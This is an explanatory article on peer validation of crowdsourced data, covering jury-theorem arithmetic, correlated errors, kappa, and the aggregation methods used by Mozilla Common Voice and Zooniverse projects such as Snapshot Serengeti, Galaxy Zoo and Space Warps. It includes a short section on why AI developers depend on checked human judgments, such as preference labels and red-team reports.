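# Peer validation of crowdsourced data and its use in AI oversight

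## What peer validation is and when agreement signals truth

Peer validation means having other contributors check a contribution, instead of an expert or the platform's owner. For example, a volunteer records a sentence, and two other volunteers listen to check that the words match the text. In an online encyclopedia, an editor changes an article, and later editors keep the change or undo it. The contributor who does the checking is the validator. Projects that rely on volunteers or cheap online labour use peer validation mostly because material arrives faster than any staff could read it, and in many cases the staff don't know the right answer either.

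Expert review is the obvious alternative to peer validation. A trained person judges each contribution and that judgment is final, which works well until there are more contributions than the expert has time to review. Another common tool is the gold item, a test item with a known answer that the owner mixes in with ordinary items. Gold items measure validators' accuracy but don't evaluate the contributions themselves. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, giving each worker a number of gold items equal to the square root of the number of labels they provide. Someone who labels 400 items would therefore get 20 gold items. This gives only a rough estimate, since a worker whose true accuracy is 80% can easily score anywhere from 13 to 19 out of 20.

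Gold items also cost money because somebody has to pay experts to label them, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out. If the pool is small, workers start to recognise the repeats, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that annotators can collude against gold items. Above all, gold items require some ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the validators' opinions, while peer validation can run without any.

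### Four platforms, four questions

Common Voice is Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech, which developers use to train speech recognition. According to Mozilla's *Why Common Voice?*, a clip enters the dataset once two listeners approve it, and goes to a "Clip Graveyard" after two rejections.

Zooniverse is a citizen-science site where volunteers classify galaxies, animals and historical records for researchers. By June 2026, more than three million volunteers had made over one billion classifications (University of Minnesota, 2026). Several people look at each item, and the research team combines their answers into one.

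Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most edits appear immediately. Other editors check them afterwards by correcting the text, reverting it or leaving it as it is.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it. Settlement, the decision on whether the event happened, determines who gets paid.

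| | What does a person contribute? | Who checks it? | What counts as agreement? | Does anyone learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | A recorded sentence | Other volunteers | Two matching votes | Not as a rule |
| Zooniverse | A label for an item | Other volunteers labelling the same item | Whatever rule the research team picks | For most items, no |
| Wikipedia | An edit | Later editors | The edit survives | Sometimes, if a good source settles it |
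| Prediction markets | A bet at a price | Traders who take the other side | The market price | Usually, at settlement |

Zooniverse's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells volunteers that the researchers don't know the correct answer for most of the items on the site. Agreement between volunteers therefore has to stand in for truth, and whether it can depends partly on arithmetic.

### The majority rule

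Suppose three validators answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The aggregation rule, which turns their judgments into one decision, is a simple majority.

The majority is right in two cases. All three validators may be right, which has probability p³. Or two are right and one is wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p) for any particular odd one out, and there are three candidates for that role. The total is

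p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three validators are each right with probability p = 0.8, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896, so it errs about one time in ten, while a single validator errs one time in five. The gain in accuracy over a single validator is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive only if p is above one half. If p is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single validator. With fifteen validators at p = 0.8, the probability that at least eight are right is about 0.996.

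The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of the theorem, which assumes that voters are independent and that all have the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises with group size (counting odd sizes only) and converges to 1. If about 550 such voters were each right 55% of the time, their majority would be right on 99% of questions.

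### When validators err together

The assumption that fails is independence. Suppose the validators in the example judge separately half the time and share a single judgment, also right 80% of the time, the other half. Each validator is as accurate as before, but the accuracy of a majority of three falls to 0.5 × 0.896 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.848. Fifteen validators reach about 0.898, compared with 0.996 if they were independent, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 0.9.

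| Validators | Independent | Sharing one judgment half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.848 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 0.898 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.900 |

A lone validator's 20% error rate consists of 10 points from the shared occasions and 10 from the separate ones. Three validators cut the separate part to about 5 points, and fifteen cut it to 0.2, because validators who get it right usually outvote those who don't. The shared part stays at 10 points however many people join, because on those occasions they all cast the same vote.

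A correlated error is a mistake that several validators make because of a shared cause, even if they have no contact with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot does not make votes independent, because voters can still be influenced by the same evidence, language or method, or even by heat or noise in the room. Two Common Voice listeners can both reject a correct pronunciation because neither has heard the dialect, and two Zooniverse volunteers can both misread the same blurred photograph.

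Some items mislead most people. Suppose each validator is right only 30% of the time on a certain kind of misleading clip. A majority vote will then be right on 22% of those clips with three validators, and on 5% with fifteen. So a project that collects more votes on doubtful items will make some of its errors look more certain. According to the encyclopedia, as a group becomes very large, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

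*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in a real panel of nine language models (programs that generate text) answering questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. The nine models had φ = 0.391, so they were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. In the half-shared example above, the correlation is 0.5, so fifteen validators are equivalent to about 1.9.

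Human panels did better by the same measure, at roughly 4 to 6 effective votes from ten labels. That figure is uncertain because Kohli drew the labels from a pool as if the annotators were interchangeable, which hides any clusters of like-minded people. "Error" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, so the benchmark itself came from peer validation.

Influence between voters also makes a majority less reliable. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that, in one model of such influence, the majority is still more likely to be right than an individual, but its accuracy need not approach certainty as the group grows. Editors and traders are open to this kind of influence because they can see what others think before they act.

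A unanimous vote is weaker evidence when validators do not judge independently. Three independent validators, each with an accuracy of 0.8, agree unanimously 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right in 98.5% of cases. If they share a single judgment half the time, they agree unanimously 76% of the time but are right in only 86% of those cases. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

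Good independent judges normally disagree some of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two of them dissent in 61% of cases. If a panel splits less than its members' accuracy would predict, after allowing for easy questions and unequal skill, its members are probably not independent.

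More sophisticated ways of combining votes help only a little when validators make the same errors. Weighting votes by each validator's skill corrects for unequal validators, but in Kohli's data the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Payment rules that reward honesty without an answer key also rely on how reports relate to one another, so they can reward a mistake that everyone shares. Information from outside the panel does expose correlated error. A gold item that nearly every validator fails is strong evidence of a common cause, so it is worth keeping a few gold items even when the crowd validates everything else.

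### Agreement corrected for chance

Projects often report how frequently their validators agree, but that figure can overstate how reliable the validators are. Suppose two listeners judge the same 100 clips and each approves 90. They both approve 82, both reject 2, and disagree on the other 16, so they agree on 84%. But two people who each approved 90% of clips at random, without listening, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them.

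Cohen's kappa is the standard correction. As *Beyond kappa* sets out, it starts from the observed agreement and the agreement one would expect if the two raters' verdicts had no connection. Kappa is the first minus the second, divided by the most that difference could have been:

(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same listeners had each approved half the clips and still agreed on 84, the agreement expected by chance would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.68.

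Kappa can be low even when raters agree for good reason. In the example, perhaps 90% of the clips really were fine and the listeners approved them because they listened carefully. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* lists two main criticisms of kappa: it gives no credit for agreement that comes from expertise when one category dominates, and its model of chance is unrealistic because nobody rates by pure guessing. A low kappa on lopsided data is therefore only a reason to look closer.

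A high kappa doesn't establish accuracy either. Suppose 20 of the 100 clips come from speakers with an unfamiliar accent, who read them all correctly, and both listeners reject exactly those 20 and approve the rest. Kappa is a perfect 1, but one clip in five has the wrong verdict, and all the errors are on clips from the speakers with that accent. No statistic calculated only from the validators' answers can detect these errors.

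### Why AI developers need checked judgments

Companies that build AI models collect human judgments in large numbers, often on questions with no answer key.

The most common kind is the preference comparison, in which a person judges which of two model answers is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that picking the better answer is far easier than writing a good one, and that the chosen answer may be wrong, only less so than the other. The judgments are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the stronger claim that annotators often have no real preference to report. The jury theorem doesn't apply in those cases, because it assumes that one option is correct.

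Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Over many comparisons, individual annotators' random errors largely cancel, but the reward model learns a bias they share as it would any other pattern in the data. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for flattery among these biases.

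Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully, so that developers can fix the faults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes it as adversarial testing. Practitioners' ideas of the job vary with their training. In the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), those from language processing thought of it in terms of familiar classification tasks. Like any other contribution, a red-teamer's report has to be checked. Someone must decide whether the output was harmful and whether the attack works a second time.

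*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the wider problem, scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant making good use of limited human supervision in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. A crowd might relieve the shortage of supervision in the first definition. The second is harder for a crowd because, on a task beyond everyone's competence, the chance that a validator is right (p) may fall below one half, and then adding validators makes the answer worse. According to the same paper, no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production, and its authors know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

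## Voting to a fixed threshold on Common Voice

Common Voice has the simplest aggregation rule of the four platforms. Two matching votes decide whether a clip is accepted, no matter who casts them or how hard the clip is to judge. Volunteers also vote this way on some of the sentences before anyone reads them aloud.

### From sentence to dataset

One sentence in the English collection is "The Rockingham site was redeveloped and sub-divided into residential lots." If a volunteer submitted it through the website, software checked its length and looked for numbers and foreign alphabets before other volunteers reviewed it. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *the new common voice sentence collector*, reviewers press yes if a sentence makes sense and meets the guidelines, no if it doesn't, and skip if unsure. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Common Voice*, the project's founding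 paper, that two of three reviewers must approve a sentence.

The order in which reviewers see sentences greatly affects how many votes are needed. In the forum thread *Sentence Approval Upvotes*, volunteers preparing the Swahili collection needed 5,000 approved sentences from a pool of 35,000. One of them estimated by simulation that this would take about 22,000 votes if reviewers saw sentences in random order, and about 10,000 if they didn't. Random order leaves thousands of sentences with only one vote, so the site shows the sentences with the most votes first.

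The Rockingham sentence probably didn't go through this process. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the datasheet for the English release of March 2026, lists Wikipedia as the source of 92.9% of the sentences. For Wikipedia text, volunteers write extraction rules for their language and check a sample of the output. Once the error rate is low enough, software takes up to three sentences from each article, a limit set by a legal agreement, and adds them without individual review. The datasheet counts 1,681,626 English sentences as validated, but most of them were never voted on.

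Next, a volunteer reads the sentence aloud. Other volunteers play the clip with the text in front of them and answer Mozilla's question, "did they accurately speak the sentence below?" A yes is an up-vote and a no a down-vote. If the first two listeners disagree, a third decides. In the thread *How clips validation works?*, project staff call this a "2 out of 3" rule and say they took it from research on crowdsourcing.

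Votes can tie at 2–2 because the site sometimes sends a clip with one vote each way to several people at the same moment. The thread *How does validating/ voting work, exactly?* quotes comments in the release software saying that a clip with three or more votes, equally divided, counts as invalid because opinions diverge too much to be reliable. The website keeps offering the clip to listeners.

Rejecting tied clips is a cautious choice. If listeners err independently, and equally often on good and bad clips, a 2–2 tie is no evidence either way. In a collection where 88% of clips are good, 88% of the tied clips would be good too. Rejecting ties makes more sense if they mostly occur on clips with something odd about them.

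At each release the software sorts the clips into three groups, as Mozilla's *CorporaCreator* (2018) documents: validated, invalidated and "other". The "other" group holds clips without enough votes for a verdict, including those with one yes and one no. Only validated clips go into the official sets for training and testing speech recognisers, and by default each sentence can appear only once across those sets. In the English 25.0 release, the sets contain 1,180,618 of the 1,881,067 validated clips.

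| Group in English 25.0 | Share of clips | Number of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 73.1% | 1,881,067 |
| Invalidated | 12.1% | 310,527 |
| "Other" (unresolved) | 14.9% | 382,810 |
| All clips | | 2,574,404 |

Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025), the announcement of release 24.0, lists 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, with 25,886 hours validated. Release 26.0 added another 598 hours, or about 593,000 clips, in June 2026, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*. About a quarter of the read speech was still waiting for votes.

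The validated share varies widely between languages. Volunteers had validated 1,389 of 1,486 hours of German recordings by Mozilla Common Voice's release 25.0. *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Alam, Sushmit and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteers had validated only 56 of 399 hours in an early Bengali release.

### How many bad clips pass

Suppose each listener gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently of the others. A third vote can't overturn two matching ones, so stopping at two matching votes is exactly as accurate as taking a majority of three, which is right with probability 0.896. A bad clip therefore passes with probability 0.104. The first two listeners agree 68% of the time, so stopping early reduces the average number of votes per clip from three to 2 × 0.68 + 3 × 0.32 = 2.32.

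The quality of the accepted pile also depends on how many bad clips come in. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 clips are bad.

| Votes (yes–no) | Verdict | Good clips | Bad clips | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | Accepted | 563 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 2–1 | Accepted | 225 | 8 | 3.3% |
| 1–2 | Rejected | 56 | 31 | 35% |
| 0–2 | Rejected | 35 | 77 | 69% |

About 1.6% of the accepted clips are bad, down from 12% before the vote. Of the roughly 199 rejected clips, 92 are good. Good clips are so common that even a low rate of wrongful rejection discards many of them. A clip rejected by a 1–2 vote is more likely to be good than bad.

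The 20% and the 12% are assumptions, and the published counts can't confirm them. Listeners rejected 14.2% of the English clips on which they reached a verdict. That rate is equally consistent with listeners who err 20% of the time when about 5% of clips are bad and listeners who err 10% of the time when 12% are bad. To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to establish the ground truth for a sample of clips.

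The Bengali release provides a rough check on the share of bad clips. Alam and colleagues randomly sampled 720 validated and unvalidated recordings and found that 4.4% were muffled, 1.3% had stuttering and 0.7% contained no speech. Smaller numbers were unfinished, too fast, noisy or incomprehensible. If no clip had two faults, 8.5% of the sample was faulty. The survey did not cover misread words, so 12% is a reasonable guess for the total share of bad clips. However, a listener might well accept a muffled clip if the words are right.

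Independence is the less plausible assumption. If listeners share a loose idea of what the guidelines allow, for example, their errors are correlated and the figure of 0.104 is too low.

### What the votes get wrong on single clips

Maison and Estève (2023), in *Some voices are too common*, examined release 12.0 of the French collection, which had 666,754 validated clips, 58,418 invalidated clips and 34,255 in the "other" group. They listened to samples and found good clips that volunteers had rejected and bad clips that volunteers had accepted, but they don't report how many of either.

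The French counts limit how often listeners could have voted no on good clips. Volunteers rejected 8.1% of the clips that got a verdict. If they had wrongly voted no on good clips 20% of the time, they would have rejected at least 10.4% of clips even if every clip had been good, and more if their errors were correlated. The 20% in the example is therefore too high for French listeners judging good clips, though it could be right or too low for bad ones.

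Maison and Estève also measured how much the verdicts matter to a developer. They took a speech model already trained on 7,739 hours of French audio and trained it further on different sets of 50,000 clips, about 71 hours each. On the same test set, the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the model gets wrong, was 13.7% with randomly chosen validated clips, 13.7% with clips that had no down-votes, 13.9% with the clips that had the most up-votes, and 16.7% with rejected clips.

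Stricter filtering probably brought no gain because it barely changed the training data. In the example above, dropping every clip with a down-vote lowers the share of bad clips from 1.6% to 0.8%. More surprisingly, a model trained entirely on clips that volunteers had rejected made only about a fifth more errors. Maison and Estève conclude that the invalidated clips still include a lot of usable audio and that Common Voice could reject less strictly.

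The experiment doesn't show what fraction of the rejected clips are good, because a clip with one misread word can still help train a model on the other words. The rejected clips also probably had an advantage because they came from 9,365 speakers, while the random validated sets averaged about 5,275, and Maison and Estève found that more speakers meant fewer errors. Bad clips do more harm in a test set than in training, since each misread word there counts as the model's mistake. A looser rule might therefore suit training data but not test data.

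### Faults of the whole collection

More worrying problems appeared when people examined many clips together. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited Common Voice 17.0 and two other speech collections. They computed statistics such as clip length for every language, and native speakers of around 40 languages each reviewed 100 random samples of text and audio per collection. Except when counting speakers, the audit used only validated clips, so listeners had already approved the recordings in which it found faults.

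In 35 languages the median clip lasted less than four seconds, and in Taiwanese Southern Min 2.45 seconds. The volunteers had been reading isolated words and short phrases. In Serbian, Basaa, Zaza and Taiwanese Southern Min, less than half of the audio was speech, and much of the rest was silence while people operated their devices. A recogniser trained on such clips may fail on longer speech, for example when someone uses it to subtitle a video.

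The text prompts were often repetitive. Lau and colleagues found at least hundreds of sentences in Catalan and in three Chinese collections that seemed to come from a fixed template. One Catalan series translates as "I have never been to", followed by one town after another. The thread *Russian senteces are low quality* lists similar Russian sentences, which announce a speech by the president of the Republic of Cyprus, then Palau, then Peru, and so on. The release software removes repeats of the same sentence, but it doesn't catch these because each one is different.

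Some collections mixed writing systems. Norwegian has two written standards, Nynorsk and Bokmål, which spell many common words differently. Of 1,174 validated sentences labelled as Nynorsk, 65% were recognisably Nynorsk, 8% were Bokmål and 14% mixed the two, while the rest had no distinguishing features. A speech recogniser that identifies a word correctly still gets an error if it spells the word in the other standard. A model trained on Bokmål had a word error rate of 49.1% on this collection, against 23.8% on a mostly Bokmål one. Lau and colleagues found that most of the wrongly substituted words were spelling variants.

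The Taiwanese Southern Min dataset combined several of these faults, and Lau and colleagues call it nearly unusable without major cleaning. Nearly every prompt was a dictionary-like word or short phrase written twice, in Chinese characters and in Latin letters, but speakers read it only once, so the text didn't match the audio. A listener who heard the right word would naturally vote yes despite the mismatch. The contributors included both scripts to let everyone take part, because most speakers of the language aren't proficient at reading it, and those who are prefer different scripts.

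Votes on single clips could not have revealed most of these problems. For example, one collection of 1,000 clips might have a different subject in every sentence, while in another every sentence says that the speaker has never been to some town. If the speakers read every sentence correctly and the listeners approve every clip, the two collections have identical voting records, so no aggregation rule can distinguish them. More or better listeners wouldn't help, because "yes" is the right answer to the question they are asked about each clip.

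Votes on individual clips also can't show that a collection has too few speakers, since each clip may be perfect. Maison and Estève found that one person had recorded 7% of the clips in the French training set and ten people had recorded a quarter of them.

A program can easily find some of these faults by counting speakers, measuring clip lengths and flagging sentences that share most of their words. Mixed scripts and dialects are harder to find, and Lau and colleagues argue that this usually requires someone who knows the language. They recommend that communities settle the script and dialect before recording starts, and that projects combine automatic checks with human review. Common Voice already does something similar with Wikipedia text, where volunteers judge the extraction rules by checking a sample of the output.

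Listeners who hear enough clips in a row sometimes notice a pattern across them. In September 2026 Libra, a volunteer, estimated in *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices* that 40–50% of an informal sample of 100 to 200 Russian clips were computer-generated voices. Synthetic voices usually speak the sentence accurately, and an earlier contributor had assumed they were welcome. The voting screen has no button for reporting that half a collection sounds artificial, so Libra had to raise the problem on the forum.

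Staff replied that synthetic voices were not welcome and asked Libra to vote no on them. Voting removes the clips one at a time, and each removal takes at least two listeners. Libra suggested excluding every recording from the accounts responsible, which would be much faster if a few accounts had uploaded most of the synthetic clips.

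## Repeated labels weighted by skill on Zooniverse

Common Voice usually settles a clip with two or three equally weighted votes. On Zooniverse, one galaxy picture may get 40 labels, and some projects give more weight to volunteers with a good record. Volunteers normally label each image separately. When an image has enough labels, the project retires it, taking it out of circulation.

### When to retire an image

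The simplest rule is a fixed limit, which Galaxy Zoo, the longest-running project on the site, sets at about 40 labels per galaxy. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, applied this limit to the first 16,671 images of a new survey. Each volunteer first says whether the galaxy is smooth, has features or a disc, or isn't a galaxy. The later questions depend on that answer, which is one reason for the high limit. If 30% of 40 volunteers see features, only 12 go on to the question about spiral arms.

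Other projects choose the vote limit by trial. For *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies* (2026), 400 volunteers classified 290 galaxies, with 20 votes on each. The majority label after five votes differed from the label after 20 for 10% of the galaxies. After ten votes it differed for 4%, so the researchers chose a limit of ten. A trial like this measures how often more votes change the label, but not whether the label is right.

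A fixed limit also spends as many labels on an obvious image as on a puzzling one. Snapshot Serengeti, which asks volunteers to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park, retires images early when people agree. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, give the rules. An image leaves circulation when any of these is true:

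- The first five volunteers all answered "nothing here".
- Ten volunteers in total answered "nothing here".
- Ten volunteers named the same species or combination of species.
- Volunteers have named species 25 times, whether or not they agree.

The first rule saves a lot of work, because volunteers found no animal in about 73% of the 1.2 million image sets. It is also the riskiest rule. If each volunteer independently misses an animal 20% of the time, five in a row will miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if grass hides most of the animal and each volunteer misses it 60% of the time, the project will retire 8% of such images as empty after five votes.

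### What repetition achieved in the Serengeti

Snapshot Serengeti labels each image with the species that gets the most votes, even if no species has a majority. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared these labels with expert identifications of 3,829 random images. They matched on 3,750 (97.9%). More than a third of the mismatches were images that the experts considered impossible to identify. Volunteers couldn't say so, because the site has no "I don't know" button. People had used one too often in an earlier test.

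Single experts scored 96.6% by the same standard, slightly below the crowd, but the comparison probably favors the crowd a little. When an expert and the crowd disagreed, two of the researchers looked at the image again and made the final decision. When the expert and the crowd agreed, nobody looked again unless the expert had marked the image as difficult. The second look could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but hardly ever the reverse.

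A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time. Five volunteers together reached 90%, ten reached 95%, and accuracy levelled off near 98% after twenty. If volunteers' errors were independent, a majority of five would be right on 97% of images. The shortfall suggests that volunteers tend to get the same difficult images wrong, so a sixth or seventh volunteer is likely to make the same mistake on them.

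Most of those difficulties involve rare species. Volunteers' combined answers were right for every giraffe and hippopotamus in the sample, but they were right for only 70% of the images labelled as jackals and 50% of those labelled as aardwolves. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy stayed low even with 30 volunteers. Swanson and colleagues suggest that volunteers get little practice identifying rare animals and are especially keen to report them.

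Rarity also makes false alarms more damaging. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a striped hyena, and the crowd recognises every hyena but also mistakes one in 1,000 other animals for a hyena. The crowd is then right 99.9% of the time, but about half of the photographs it labels as hyenas show other animals, so a researcher who studies hyenas can't rely on the overall accuracy.

### Sending doubtful images to experts

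The spread of the votes helps to identify the doubtful images. Swanson and colleagues tested three measures of certainty. Fraction support is the share of votes for the winning species. Fraction blank is the share of volunteers who saw nothing in an image that the crowd decided had an animal in it. Evenness measures how widely the votes are scattered:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S,

where S is the number of species that volunteers named and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. It is 0 if everyone names the same species and 1 if the votes are equally divided. If 7 volunteers say wildebeest, 5 buffalo and 3 topi, the answer is wildebeest, fraction support is 47% and evenness is 0.95. If 14 say wildebeest and one says buffalo, evenness is 0.35.

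Evenness was the best predictor of a correct answer. The crowd was right on 99.8% of images with evenness below 0.5, on 85% of those above 0.5, and on 71% of those above 0.75. Fraction blank best predicted which images even experts couldn't identify, apparently because some people click "nothing here" when they see only a blur.

For a study of a rare species, Swanson and colleagues recommend that an expert check every image with an evenness above 0.5 that the crowd labeled as that species or a similar-looking one. Checking the first group removes false positives, and checking the second recovers missed animals. Neither check would catch a confident mistake, since an image that everyone misreads the same way has an evenness of 0. The 99.8% figure shows that such mistakes were rare in the Serengeti, but it may not hold elsewhere. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen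 science approaches* reports 93.5% overall accuracy for a similar project in the Amazon.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

Snapshot Serengeti counts every vote equally. The classic way to weight votes by skill is a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each volunteer a table of error rates, such as this invented one:

| True content | Says "animal" | Says "nothing here" |
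|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| No animal | 0.02 | 0.98 |

This volunteer often misses animals but almost never reports one that isn't there. They are 35 times as likely to report an animal when the image contains one as when it is empty, but only about three times as likely to answer "nothing here" when the image is empty as when it contains an animal. Their reports of animals are therefore much stronger evidence than their reports of empty images, and a single accuracy score would not show this difference.

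The difficulty is that filling in the table seems to require the true labels, which nobody has. The model treats them as unknown and estimates them together with the tables. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes the two alternating steps, which in practice go like this:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how common each label is and fill in each volunteer's table.
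3. Use the tables to work out how probable each label is for each image. The probability of label k is proportional to πₖ × C₁(k) × C₂(k) × …, where πₖ is the share of images with that label and Cⱼ(k) is the probability that volunteer j would give the answer they gave if k were true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities instead of firm guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 images. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each person a single accuracy figure instead of a full table and assume that yes and no are equally common.

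| Votes | Images | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 50 | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Cleo disagrees with the others | 36 | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Ben disagrees with the others | 7 | 64% | 58% |
| Ada disagrees with the others | 7 | 64% | 58% |

Ada and Ben each side with the majority on 93 images and Cleo on 64, so the first accuracy estimates are 93%, 93% and 64%. Further rounds change these to 92%, 92% and 58%, so Cleo's vote counts for little. If Ada and Cleo outvote Ben, their label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

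The same votes would fit the model equally well if all three volunteers were usually wrong, with accuracies of 8%, 8% and 42%. Starting the fit from the majority vote leads to the more sensible solution. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two language models instead of people. It started from 400 human labels and built in a preference for accurate tables.

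### When the model fails

The most serious failure occurs when most volunteers share an error. Suppose the 36 images on which Cleo disagrees all show faint spiral arms that only Cleo can recognise, and the majority is right about the other 64. Then Cleo is right on all 100 images, and Ada and Ben are right on 57 each. The votes are the same as before, so the model still estimates Cleo's accuracy at 58% and the other two's at 92%. It gives the least weight to the best volunteer and assigns a 99% probability to each of 36 wrong answers.

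The model goes wrong here because it assumes that volunteers err independently for a given true label, so when Ada and Ben repeatedly agree, it attributes their agreement to skill. Gold items could correct this, but only if they included faint spirals.

Galaxy Zoo volunteers make an error of this kind. Distant galaxies appear small and blurred, so volunteers tend to call them smooth whatever their true shape. Weighting the volunteers can't recover detail that isn't in the picture. Astronomers have sometimes adjusted the vote shares by estimating how a galaxy would have looked from closer up, but Pearson and colleagues left the votes they used unadjusted and noted earlier advice to apply such adjustments only to whole populations of galaxies.

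The model also assumes that a volunteer's error rates are the same for every item with a given true label, as *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) explains. It treats a lion in full view and the tail of a lion behind a bush as equally hard to identify, although the Serengeti results suggest that difficulty varies between images of the same species.

Sparse data is another problem. A full table for Snapshot Serengeti's 48 species and species groups would have 2,304 entries for each volunteer. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020) describes a search for rare astronomical objects in which most volunteers classified fewer than twenty images.

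Majority voting makes fewer assumptions that could be wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes it as robust and the Dawid-Skene method as sensitive to a wrong model. Ahuja, Rosser and Grover (2021), in *Is that a Duiker or Dik Dik Next to the Giraffe?*, conclude from earlier research that the more complex methods bring only modest improvements.

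Earlier rounds of Galaxy Zoo used a simpler weight based on how consistently a volunteer agreed with others. Anyone with a consistency score k of at least 0.6 got a full vote, and anyone below that got (k/0.6)^8.5 of one, so a score of 0.5 left about a fifth of a vote. The main effect was to effectively remove the votes of a few people who had labelled hundreds of images "star or artifact", an answer that used to bring up the next picture immediately. In the new survey that answer led to more questions. With this shortcut gone, Pearson and colleagues found no more cases. The weighting would have reduced the votes of only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers, so the team dropped it.

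### SWAP and the value of known answers

Weighting helped much more in Space Warps, a Zooniverse search for gravitational lenses. A lens is a massive galaxy or group of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of an object behind it into arcs or several images. In *Space Warps*, Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) expected only about 100 lenses in 430,000 images. They mixed in gold items, some with simulated lenses and others that experts had found to contain none. Gold items made up two in five of the first images a volunteer saw and later one in ten, and volunteers learned at once whether they had been right about each one.

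The project's algorithm, SWAP (Space Warps Analysis Pipeline), fills in each volunteer's error table from these gold items. It then updates the probability that an image contains a lens after every vote, using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the starting probability, or prior, is 0.10, and a volunteer says yes to 90% of images with a lens and 20% of those without. After a yes, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33.

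This becomes the prior for the next vote. If two more volunteers with the same table say yes, the probability rises to 0.69 and then 0.91. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. A no divides them by 8, because these volunteers rarely miss a lens. If a fourth volunteer then said no, the probability would fall to 0.56.

Space Warps used a prior of 0.0002, retired an image as empty when its probability fell below one in ten million, and marked it as a candidate when its probability rose above 0.95. With volunteers like those in the example, four straight no votes would retire an image and eight straight yes votes would make it a candidate. In practice, images typically needed around ten votes. A volunteer who was always wrong would still be useful, because SWAP would estimate their accuracy from the gold items and count each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

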